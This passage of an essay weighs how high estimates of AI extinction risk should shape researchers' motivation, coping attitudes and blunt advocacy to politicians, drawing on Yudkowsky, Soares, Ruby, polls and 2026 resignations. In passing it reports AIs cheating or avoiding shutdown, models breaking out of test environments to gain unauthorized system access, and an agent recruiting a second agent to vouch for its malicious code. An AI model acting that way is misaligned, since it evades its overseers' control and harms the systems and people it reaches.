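Doubling the odds of survival raises its probability most when that probability starts at about 41%, which is close to the researcher's estimate of 43%. Starting from 1%, the gain is about a seventeenth as large.

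Bits add up, however. Seven projects that each double the odds would turn 1 to 99 into 128 to 99, a 56% chance. With only six of them the chance would be 39%, so each project makes a difference of 17 points, even though the first to finish seemed to add only one. Yudkowsky agreed that enough bits would mean survival, but told readers not to get their hopes up because he expected more bad news to cancel the gains. Each project also makes less difference if the person who says 1% has already allowed for the other six, because the seventh then raises the chance only to 2%.

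Yudkowsky valued some bits more than others when he decided how hard to work. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, and had knowingly burned himself out to some degree, because effort mattered more then. By 2022 he was trying a little less hard.

The new goal doesn't require anyone to change an estimate. Its weakness is that a researcher can't observe whether her project raised humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% or left it unchanged, so she can easily credit herself with progress she didn't make. Ruby, who writes on LessWrong, sees an advantage in the goal being attainable. In a footnote to *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), he recalls Yudkowsky claiming that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70% chance of success. People may be that confident of improving the odds a little even when they can't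 be that confident of survival, so they have less need to fool themselves.

### Which efforts lose value when survival is unlikely

If someone values survival equally however likely it is, raising its probability from 1% to 2% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. With eight billion people alive, either increase saves 80 million lives in expectation. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World*, a post that credits the idea to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, also counts the far larger civilization that might one day spread beyond Earth. It concludes that trying hard can be worth as much as saving a whole planet's civilization, even if humanity is probably doomed. It compares worrying about risk that nobody can change to worrying about sunk costs.

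A low chance of survival makes an effort less valuable only if it makes the effort less likely to help.

Suppose the researcher's technique for detecting deception saves humanity only if it works, the companies adopt it, and no careless company builds superintelligence first. If she thinks the last two conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance, then making the technique 10 points more likely to work adds 2.5 points to humanity's chance of survival. If she later decides that each has only a 10% chance, the same improvement adds 0.1 points. That makes her work 96% less valuable, so she may reasonably look for something else to do.

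Her work on a treaty is different. She puts survival at 95% with a treaty and 30% without one, so each extra point of probability that governments sign adds 0.65 points to the probability of survival. If she lowered her estimate of survival without a treaty to 1%, each extra point would add 0.94, and the treaty would be more worth working on. When the student hears a high estimate, he should ask which parts of the problem look bad, because the answer may affect what he works on more than the total does.

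None of this guarantees that he will feel like doing it. A person may accept every step of an expected-value calculation and still not get out of bed, which is why people have proposed so many attitudes to go with the calculation.

### Playing to outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's strategy and objected only to the mindset. The phrase "dying with dignity" made him think more of dying than of dignity, and when he searched the web for it, he mostly found results about terminally ill patients ending their own lives. He preferred to picture a losing Magic player who still watches for the cards that could save her (her "outs"). He also wanted to keep hope, because thinking about a wonderful future got him up in the morning, and he saw no conflict between hope and accepting long odds.

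The objection is that people who look for outs will find the ones they want to find. Ladish raised it himself and acknowledged that his framing carried this risk. He answered that people have to find a real out before they can play to it. Those who have none should search for alignment strategies, exceptionally talented people, or policies that would allow more time, instead of backing whatever comes closest to a plan. One person in the discussion took the advice this way, saying that they knew of no outs and were working on things an out would probably need.

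In *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025), Ruby still worries that the card-game analogy encourages people to devise complete plans for victory, when it may be wiser to make a general improvement such as better tools for seeing inside AI models. A Magic player who reviewed the post told him that playing to one's outs might mean relying on a 10% event followed by an independent 30% one. That 3% chance is excellent in a game that is otherwise lost, but a similar plan for AI could lower the chance of survival. Suppose the routes to survival that nobody has noticed add up to a 5% chance, and pursuing the 3% plan would cut that to 1%. The total chance would then fall from 5% to about 4%.

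Ladish's version leaves the estimate alone, because he says openly that the player loses in most cases. The estimate could still drift over the years, as it could with any hopeful assumption. Ruby also doubted that many people can stay motivated while truly expecting to fail. He suspected that those who do have quietly adopted the goal of playing well, which he thought was fine and much the same as earning dignity points.

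Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejected dignity points altogether. As Ruby quotes him, he imagined his mother trapped in a vault and argued that searching for dignified plans is different from searching for plans that would get her out. This is wrong by Yudkowsky's definition, which measures dignity by the log odds of success, so any plan that makes her escape more likely is also more dignified. Ruby said the two searches differ only for someone who is bad at making dignified plans.

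But Yudkowsky's examples go beyond his definition. He said it would be more dignified, and look better on humanity's tombstone, if people heroically warned the managers of an AI project and the managers found reasonable excuses to carry on. Such a warning could raise the odds beforehand, since the managers might have listened. Yet someone who pictures the tombstone may settle for having warned them, while someone who pictures her mother will keep rewording the warning until they listen. Turner seems right that the two images encourage different behavior in some people, even though the mathematics is the same. Ruby's experience shows that thinking about how you will look back needn't make you settle for less. When his wife had cancer, he did many things because he didn't want to think later of something that might have helped. She recovered. He wasn't sure whether that motive supported Yudkowsky's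 view or Turner's.

Turner also questioned whether a pessimistic estimate requires a gloomy mood. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022), a guide to what people in the field have written about coping, quotes his remark that "We do not live in a story". He accepted, for the sake of argument, that the expected future was horrible, and asked what theorem required him to be glum about it.

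### Separating mood from the estimate

Soares had given similar advice years before, in a series of essays on motivation. He wrote that many people seem to have a "grim-o-meter" that they dutifully keep in line with the state of the world. The meter has only a few settings, while the world has billions of people and an enormous possible future, so an accurate reading would be stuck at the maximum. He thought grimness was useful for buckling down when a person's immediate work gets harder, so it should rise with the difficulty of that work and ease when she has a chance to rest. She could look hard at the bad things in the world and then go on a picnic and enjoy it.

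This advice is the easiest to reconcile with an honest estimate because it concerns only how a person feels. But some listeners take calm as a sign that a speaker doesn't mean what she says. The advice is also hard to follow on command. One LessWrong user wrote that Soares seemed to assume people could disconnect the meter once they noticed it, and asked what to do if they couldn't. Another replied that attention depends partly on willpower, habit and surroundings, and suggested starting on a project at once instead of setting aside time to feel sad first.

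Ruby's *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* is for people whose dread won't go away. He wrote it after becoming a parent, while believing that his daughter might not live to adolescence. He considers it legitimate to feel better by changing the reality that upsets you, correcting a belief that really is mistaken, or remembering good things alongside the bad. Adopting a comforting falsehood is illegitimate in his view, and so is filling your life with distractions until you might as well not believe in the danger. For the distress that remains, he borrows from acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to allow unpleasant feelings while pursuing what they value. He means accepting the feeling as bearable while still wanting to change the situation that causes it.

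His rule against distraction is stricter than honesty requires, at least if it applies to everyone. A person can set the subject aside for a weekend and still say 57% when someone asks on Monday. Ruby allows something similar in discussing an essay by the writer Sarah, who works on AI risk in a "Fast World" and lives in a slower one where she can let a day slip by. She calls this a form of denial and recommends it anyway. Ruby thought it was good to put the feelings aside for blocks of time but bad to always avoid them.

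Ruby also noticed pressures to raise his own p(doom). Uncertainty can be harder to bear than a settled bad answer, so he felt tempted to raise his estimate and stop there. Expecting the worst also makes each new disappointment hurt less, and he thought depression makes people's predictions gloomier. He tried to resist these pressures by continuing to think about the question, and guessed that humanity had perhaps a 3% or 5% chance of muddling through by luck. A reader thought the whole process resembled obsessive rumination and suggested a treatment borrowed from exposure therapy, in which Ruby would spend a few minutes privately entertaining the thought that p(doom) is close to 0. This wouldn't distort his estimate if he went back to the evidence afterwards, though he might understandably not want to try it.

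On the podcast, Greenberg told Rodriguez that therapists' usual advice to consider the evidence for a worry doesn't help people who have already done so and concluded that the danger is real. He asked her to imagine a dial that controlled how much fear she felt. Although she had just said that her fear seemed proportionate to the truth, she wanted to turn it far down, though not to zero. Her estimate of the danger hadn't changed, so she had evidently been treating her fear as another estimate that ought to match it. He said the right attitude is like that of a patient who will probably die, accepts the odds, and does everything to improve them.

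Greenberg's historical examples were weaker. His grandfather had feared that the Nazis would conquer the world, and people in the early 1960s had feared nuclear war. Greenberg said he didn't mean to undermine anyone's fear of AI, only to show that people have acted well under such threats. But a listener may also take comfort from the fact that neither disaster happened and lower their estimate of AI risk, even though anyone able to look back on such threats must have survived them.

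Some advice doesn't change the estimate but still weakens the reason to act. In an essay popular among people worried about AI, C. S. Lewis urged readers living under the threat of the atomic bomb to keep "doing sensible and human things" such as teaching, playing tennis and bathing the children. Ruby objects that Lewis writes as though ordinary people could do nothing about the bomb, whereas citizens of a democracy can at least lobby their governments about AI.

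### Acting for the winnable worlds

Rodriguez said she can't help in possible worlds where humanity is doomed from the start, or in those where AI was never a serious danger. She lets herself feel sad about the hopeless worlds and then acts as if she lives in one where people's efforts can make the difference. Greenberg answered that it is overconfident to be certain of doom, and that anyone who isn't certain has something to work on.

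Rodriguez supposes that *something* can help, without deciding in advance that it is her own project, so she could still welcome a better idea from somebody else. She assumes much less than the people Yudkowsky warned about, whose reasoning sounds similar but who assume that their own scheme will work because nothing matters otherwise.

The researcher could do the same with invented numbers that fit her estimate. She could assume that, whatever anyone does, humanity is doomed in 50% of possible worlds and safe in 30%, and that the outcome in the remaining 20% depends on people's efforts. If 7 of those 20 percentage points are worlds that currently end badly, the total risk is 57%. The risk within the worlds where effort matters is 7/20, or 35%.

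If she spends her working life thinking about the winnable worlds, 35% may start to feel like her p(doom). She can use that figure to choose between two research projects, as long as neither makes a difference in the other worlds. But if the student asks how bad things are, the answer is still 57%.

She also has to return to the full set of worlds for other decisions. Her retirement savings, health and friendships matter wherever she survives, including in the worlds that never needed her help. A reckless campaign that might help in the winnable worlds could do real damage in the 30% that would have been safe without it.

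This is roughly where acting as if success were possible turns into believing that it is likely. Her estimate is intact if she still reports the overall figure, still saves money, and would drop her project for a more promising one. Ruby suspected that many people fail to keep their estimate intact without noticing, saying 3% while intuitively expecting a much higher chance. He wasn't sure how often this happens, and a survey answer wouldn't reveal it. Her reaction to a failed project might reveal it, since she will be sad if she really expected a 3% chance of success but astonished if she secretly expected 70%.

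### The same words, different readers

The people who propose these attitudes mostly agree that no single one suits everybody, and Scammell and DivineMango warn that an approach that is great for one person may be bad for another. Some readers may need to grieve. Others may need to turn their terror into motivation, as the alignment researcher John Wentworth does. He wrote that a terrifying problem with no clear solution made part of him want to crack his knuckles and start. A parent commenting on the EA Forum found righteous fury at the people imposing the risk more useful than calm, but admitted that outrage feeds tribalism and confirmation bias.

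Bensinger thought Yudkowsky feared that people would lose touch with reality, while the commenter who most angrily rejected Yudkowsky's post feared that they would lose the will to fight. Bensinger recommended trying several attitudes and keeping whichever worked. He did not recommend the dignity framing to everyone, although he worked with its author. Another reader had told MIRI that the phrase itself was upsetting to run into. The person who had shared it apologized and wondered whether the same phrase might be very motivating to one group and extremely demotivating to another.

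Readers should also check whether an author's reassurance depends on a low estimate. One of the essays that Scammell and DivineMango collect argues that AI risk shouldn't change people's life plans much. It supposes a 2% chance of catastrophe and compares that with risks people already live with, such as the roughly 1% lifetime chance of dying in a car crash and the 14% chance of dying of cancer. Scammell and DivineMango note that the main argument depends on a fairly small probability of near-term doom, perhaps below 40%. The student could find the essay soothing, but if he thinks the risk is 57%, he can't accept its conclusion without also lowering his estimate. Soares's picnic example doesn't depend on the probability.

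A writer who gives an estimate and recommends an attitude can help readers by stating them separately. For example, a researcher can tell a student that her estimate is 57%, explain that she copes by working on a treaty and refusing to discuss AI at dinner, and add that colleagues with similar estimates cope in other ways. The student can then reject her way of coping without wondering whether he has also rejected her view of the danger.

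## Whether blunt warnings work with politicians and the public

A researcher who is honest with a senator still has several choices. She can open with the risk of extinction or wait until he asks what worries her most. She can ask for a treaty, or ask for mandatory safety testing and admit that she would prefer a treaty. If blunt warnings make politicians stop listening, she should keep hers as mild as honesty allows, but otherwise mildness only reduces her influence.

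Advocates of moderation argue that politicians have little attention to spare. If a visitor tells a senator that a product millions of his voters use will probably kill everyone, he may take her for a crank and ignore her sensible points about testing and cyberattacks. He also needs allies to pass anything. A colleague who worries about jobs or children's safety might support a bill that makes AI companies report accidents, but avoid one that mentions extinction. Legislators can strengthen a modest law later, but a humiliating defeat may put them off the subject for years.

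The argument for bluntness is that politicians notice when a request doesn't fit the reason given for it. A witness who says that AI may kill everyone and then asks for an annual report seems either not to mean it or to want something else. If she leaves extinction out, senators will treat AI as a normal industry and weigh her proposals against jobs and competition with China. She will also have an awkward conversation when she comes back the next year to say she was worried about extinction all along.

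### Soares's case for courage

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (June 2025), published three months before his book with Yudkowsky, Soares argues for bluntness because listeners take their cue from the speaker. He claims they will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to see a serious threat if she plainly treats it as one. He thinks advocates should politely name what they consider the real problem. An advocate can tell a senator that he needn't agree, that she would be glad to explain her reasons, and that they can work together where their interests overlap. In the comments, Soares compared people who expect disaster but speak of AI "risks" to people in a car heading for a cliff who speak of "gravity risks".

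He describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern anyone raised was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and thought the process could start in as little as three years.

The guests had softened their views for an official who was more alarmed than they sounded, so they nearly missed an ally. But the official already believed in the danger, so the dinner is not evidence of how a doubter would have reacted. Soares also mentions a more cynical explanation he has heard from others, that officials at such dinners say what they think their supporters want to hear.

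Soares cited the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blunt book, as further evidence that bluntness works. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they didn't have time. Most of the people they could reach through tenuous connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church, endorsed the book.

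Soares acknowledged that cold emails to famous people got few replies and that most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. His team tried to keep a table of all its attempts but gave up when it "devolved into chaos", so nobody can calculate an overall success rate. Even if he had picked the seven professionals at random, five out of seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 92%. People can also praise a book as important without accepting the claim in its title. The essay asked readers to pre-order the book, so Soares had a reason to emphasize the good news.

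He also reported that some members of Congress had praised the book in private, but none was yet willing to endorse it in public. This is good evidence that blunt talk doesn't end private conversations. A defender of moderation would also predict this pattern, since she worries about the public effects of blunt talk.

### The dispute over SB 1047

California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares describes the bill as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. This slightly understates its scope, because it would also have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. While some of his friends were drafting the bill, Soares advised them to say explicitly that AI threatens extinction and to give the rules some force. The bill did neither, and the legislature weakened it further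 before passing it.

One of the drafters concluded that the advice had been completely wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have survived if they had watered it down a little more. Soares concluded that the mild message had failed. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would set the United States behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares thought politicians took the bill for regulatory capture, in which large companies use rules to shut out smaller rivals, because nobody who expected extinction would ask for annual reports.

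Soares admits that the veto doesn't settle the matter, because each of them had an explanation that predicted it. The quotations don't settle it either, because politicians who dislike regulation make such remarks about most regulation. Cruz and Vance might have said the same about a bill that mentioned extinction in its first line. Newsom's veto message is slightly more informative. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did harm. That is a strange objection from anyone thinking about superintelligence, since the largest models are the most likely to reach it first. So the drafters may not have conveyed what the bill was for. But AI companies and investors had lobbied hard against the bill, and Newsom may have had reasons he left out of the message.

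A critic in the comments asked Soares who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill, one aimed openly at extinction, but had no firm view on whether it would have passed. He remembered telling the drafters that his version was less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he warned that this could be hindsight. He and the drafter, a friend, disagreed partly because the drafter wanted a law, while Soares cared more about what politicians would learn from the argument over it. He thought the actual bill had taught them that annual paperwork could handle the problem. The critic thought that bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover if it had become law, and losing that protection has to be weighed against the benefit of a better conversation.

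A year later, Soares asked the same drafter which endorsements would impress people in Washington. As the endorsements came in, the drafter described them as "slightly breaking" their own model of what people could say in public. But the drafter was still not sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder, because bluntness that works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

This caveat is hard to dismiss. Soares answers that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and that this was a large part of why he proposed the book to Yudkowsky. YouGov also found in 2023 that 46% of the 20,810 American adults it surveyed were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. However, Soares's critic thought opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares partly agreed, but gave as much credit to reports of AIs cheating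 or avoiding shutdown, and more to the people who had shown such evidence to members of Congress. If the critic is right, the drafters may have been right to be cautious in 2023, but the same caution would be a mistake now. The researcher is talking to her senator in late 2026, so she doesn't have to decide which of them is right about the past.

### Objections to bluntness

Shlegeris agreed with Soares that people shouldn't sound ashamed of their views, but thought it was usually a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so, because listeners wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots or is an ideologue who doesn't know how many people disagree. They also lose the chance to say that the claim isn't obvious to them and ask for the reasons. Shlegeris tries to signal which claims he expects people to find harder to accept. He finds it easier to persuade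 people that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take our stuff. He admitted that he had made this mistake in a talk and that a blogger had criticized him for it.

Soares accepted most of this and said he had never wanted anyone to fake certainty. He was complaining that people who lean towards a 90% estimate hedge because they fear looking overconfident to colleagues at 25%. They then fail to convey what both groups believe, that companies are recklessly building superintelligence with little idea of what they are doing. The advice therefore doesn't require a very high estimate. Another commenter rejected the claim in the book's title but agreed that people should find a position they are confident in and state it without embarrassment, for example that the threat of extinction is real and society should do more about it.

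People sometimes try to make the warning more palatable by saying that AI deserves attention even if the chance of disaster is tiny, because the loss would be so large. A commenter warned that this repels listeners, because they have heard many such appeals and learned to ignore them, and some suspect a trick. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands your wallet in exchange for a minuscule chance of an enormous reward. Soares agreed that the argument does damage, and blamed it on the timidity he was attacking. He added that almost nobody who has studied the question thinks the chance is small. Other commenters corrected him, naming a well-informed skeptic who had put it at about 1%. The correction doesn't undermine his main point. If the researcher believes the chance is 57%, the tiny-chance argument misstates her view and is less persuasive than her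 actual estimate.

Shlegeris also doubted that the problem was common, saying he knew of nobody who spoke timidly to officials because of disputes over whether the risk was 25% or 90%. Soares had the opposite impression from his own meetings, where others were surprised when someone spoke frankly and it went well. Both relied on private experiences that nobody else can check.

One commenter explained that he sounded less certain because he couldn't sincerely say "this should stop" without knowing what would replace it. With the risk at 25%, he thought, there are many possible futures in which a campaign to stop AI makes things worse. He compared this to Iranian leftists who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime and then got something they hadn't wanted. Another commenter replied that people who think this way often tell outsiders that stopping is naive, without adding that they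 would stop if they could do it safely. The first commenter agreed that he had sometimes made that mistake, and said he was trying to be more consistent about stating his wish to stop safely.

One commenter wanted advocates to go further and denounce people who work on advanced AI as evil, arguing that the public would otherwise doubt that the advocates meant their warnings. Others objected that calling people evil closes off conversation and makes it harder for them to change their minds. In his essay, Soares defends frankness about the danger but doesn't call for hostility towards the people causing it.

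### Evidence from lawmakers, experiments and polls

ControlAI, a British campaign group, talks openly about extinction, including with politicians. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), by Leticia García Martínez, describes its briefings with more than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties between late 2024 and May 2025. ControlAI asked politicians to support a statement that cites experts' warnings of extinction and calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025 more than 100 had done so.

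That is evidence against the fear that lawmakers will avoid the subject. But those who accepted a briefing were probably more open to the subject than the rest, and the supporters were well under a tenth of British parliamentarians. Signing was also easy, since it didn't commit them to a particular bill. ControlAI had no comparison group that heard a milder version, so we can't tell whether asking for the same rules on grounds of fraud or cyberattacks would have won more signatures.

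Some critics fear that talk of extinction crowds out the harm AI already does, such as bias and misinformation, which would alienate people working on those problems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, in which people read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence of how one exposure affects readers, but weaker evidence of how warnings affect a Senate committee, which may have time for only one hearing on AI this year.

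Frank warnings can also fail to persuade without doing any harm. Engagious (2026), which tests messages on the public, found that respondents supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. The policies included government safety tests, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies. But respondents did not find the case for worrying about catastrophe, which relied on other people's warnings, plausible enough.

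This helps both sides, because an advocate who wants only safety tests doesn't need to frighten anybody, while one who wants a treaty can't rely on a list of worried experts. The researcher might do better to describe something the senator can picture, such as the AI agent that set up a second agent to vouch for its malicious code, and explain why she would expect worse from a more capable system.

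Campaigners have also tried to recruit people through milder concerns. A commenter on Soares's essay who had spent about a year at PauseAI had expected people who joined over copyright or deepfakes to become concerned about extinction later. The organizers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to AI shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Campaigns on copyright also got little attention. The commenter now wants extinction at the center of everything the group does. Another commenter, a recent graduate frightened by AI, thought most people would stare blankly at talk of extinction and would listen more readily if the conversation started with jobs and deepfakes. PauseAI's experience is a reason to doubt that, although its recruitment may have failed more because of the group than the message.

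The book, a larger test of blunt warnings, appeared in September 2025 and became a bestseller. Soares had hoped that politicians, journalists and "your neighbor" would take extinction seriously by the end of that year. In October the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Signatories ranged from Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. An institute survey that month found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would significantly harm humanity if developed without proper safeguards (Future of Life Institute, 2025). That wording makes agreement more likely, and the institute was campaigning on the issue.

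Public worry was already rising before the book came out, according to YouGov polls from March 2025 and that summer, so the book may have benefited from the trend as well as contributing to it. The book doesn't seem to have made extinction a political priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken nine months after the book's publication. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but didn't list AI, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

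A senator can safely ignore a danger that his voters believe in but don't vote on. Blunt warnings may be enough to convince voters that the danger is real, but something else has to make them care enough to vote on it.

### The September 2026 warnings

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press but expressed fear to him in private. Hubinger confirmed this in the post that put the chance above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees were generally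 more concerned.

Far fewer people noticed when others left these companies with public warnings before. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the figures, and Fortune (2026) gives the latest count for Coxon.

| Date | Who left | What they warned of | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
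| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Over 150 million in two days |

Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but the words he quotes from Leike are much milder. Of the lines from Coxon, Leike and Sharma, only Coxon's mentions human extinction, which fits Soares's theory. However, Hinton gave odds of 10–20% for an AI catastrophe when he left Google in 2023 and later won a Nobel Prize, yet he didn't cause a comparable stir.

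The circumstances had also changed. Lichtenberg stresses the backlash against data centers, which became majority opposition in early 2026, so the warning reached an audience already angry with the industry. PBS recalls that OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for government support for "deliberately pacing" development. Colleagues still at Anthropic also backed Coxon immediately. With so many differences, nobody can say how much of the response was due to his bluntness.

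Lichtenberg adds a less flattering possibility, an availability cascade, as the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call it. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so they repeat it, whether or not it is true. Coxon's 150 million views are therefore no evidence that he is right, though they do mean that millions of people learned something AI researchers had been saying openly for years. Axios wrote that an esoteric debate had suddenly become a gut-level question for lawmakers and investors.

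Several politicians responded to blunt warnings with concern or proposals to restrict AI. Within about two days Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Soares recalls that earlier in 2025 Cruz had asked Elon Musk about killer robots in a rather dismissive conversation, which Soares's friends took as a bad sign. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" development. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until mandatory safeguards and testing were in place. President Trump, however, dismissed the warnings about extinction. The supportive responses are statements and proposals, which are much easier to produce than laws, but speakers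 who had lost their credibility by giving the warning would not have drawn even these.

Later polls include one that Public First ran for Politico, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and one in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Comparing them with the earlier polls could misleadingly suggest a surge.

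| Date | Pollster | Adults polled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 | 46% concerned that AI will end the human race |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument (Jain) | 3,008 registered voters | 27% think extinction from AI is likely |
| September 13–15, 2026 | Public First (The Express Tribune) | 2,064 | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity |
| September 30, 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | National sample | 73% concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |

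Most of the apparent surge could come from differences in how the polls worded their questions. Someone who puts the risk at 20% would tell The Argument that extinction isn't likely, and tell Public First three months later that the risk is significant. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a better comparison because it uses the same question each time. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

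The partisan split should worry people who favor bluntness more than angry comments on LessWrong. The US Senate needs a two-thirds majority to approve a treaty, so the researcher's 5% scenario needs support from both parties. The figures don't show that frank warnings caused the split, which might come from party leaders or from conservatives' support for a president who promotes AI. The split also isn't severe yet. In the Public First poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters.

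Support for action on AI depends on the options a poll offers. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing AI and continuing, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans want to slow development, not stop it. But 86% in the Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards even if they slowed progress. In October Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten wanted people to keep control of AI but had little confidence in either party to manage it. The public already supports safety standards, but advocates will need the extinction argument to persuade more people to support a halt.

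Fortune's AI reporter complained that the post had left people unsettled, anxious and "unsure what to do next". Frightening messages tend to work better when they include an effective action people can take, so the researcher should tell the senator about the treaty as well as the danger.

### Whether candor persuades people who suspect the motive

Some listeners took the warnings for a sales pitch. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and had to justify enormous investments, which is easier with a technology that sounds all-powerful. He jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilization can surely handle some work emails. He allows that the risk may be real and that the speakers may not mean to advertise. Ball goes further in the Prospect article *We’re all going to die, but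 not from AI*, where he says the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everybody else. He thinks journalists covering Coxon and Hubinger barely asked where the story came from and assumed that people who build the technology must know best.

Alexander, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls the theory that AI companies' warnings are marketing clearly false. His best argument is that experts without a company to promote are just as concerned. Most of the AI researchers in Grace's survey were academics, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, turned to activism without working for a major AI company. Alexander says the same of Hinton, but this is true only after Hinton left Google. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Alexander also points out that company leaders gave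 these warnings before they had companies. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, when he didn't work in technology.

This refutes the idea that companies invented the fear to raise their share price. It doesn't refute Serazio, who claims only that warnings work as advertising, whatever the intent behind them. It also doesn't fully answer Ball's complaint that the builders of AI get to define the problem, since Hinton and Bengio are builders too. But if the warnings are advertising, they seem to be poor advertising to consumers. *AI CEOs are scaring America* (Axios, March 2026) notes that portraying AI as dangerously powerful helps with fundraising but frightens customers, and cites an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively.

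About half of the people in the Public First poll thought AI leaders sincerely believed that AI could kill humanity, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Two weeks later, 74% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The polls reached different people, but the percentages are large enough that many Americans must distrust these executives in general and still think they are sincere about this danger. This is plausible because a manufacturer who says his product is dangerous seems to be speaking against his own interest.

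A softer estimate would not have helped with the 26%, who could read 10% as hype and 1% as a reassuring lie. Behavior that a salesman would avoid can change their minds. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested, and he told Axios that he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation. Suppose a listener thinks that a warning like his is equally likely to be sincere or a pitch. The listener can't tell which from the words alone, because a salesman could use them too. But if a sincere person is ten times as likely as a salesman to quit just before a payout, the resignation should raise the listener's estimate of the chance that Coxon is sincere from 50% to 91%.

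A sincere warning can still be wrong, though. Ball's point that Coxon was a junior researcher doesn't bear on whether he meant what he said, but it is entirely fair to raise when judging whether he is right. Axios thought it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does, but conceded that such vague warnings were impossible to check. Listeners who no longer suspect a researcher's motives will still need to hear the reasons for the warning.

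People who speak candidly but stay at the companies face a different suspicion, and have to be ready to explain why they are still there. Hubinger gave up nothing by agreeing with Coxon, and went on working for a company that he thought had no plan yet to make superintelligence safe. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was more shocked by his reply than by the resignation, and heard it as a threat. Hubinger could have avoided that headline by softening his estimate, but Newport objected to the work, which would have continued anyway.

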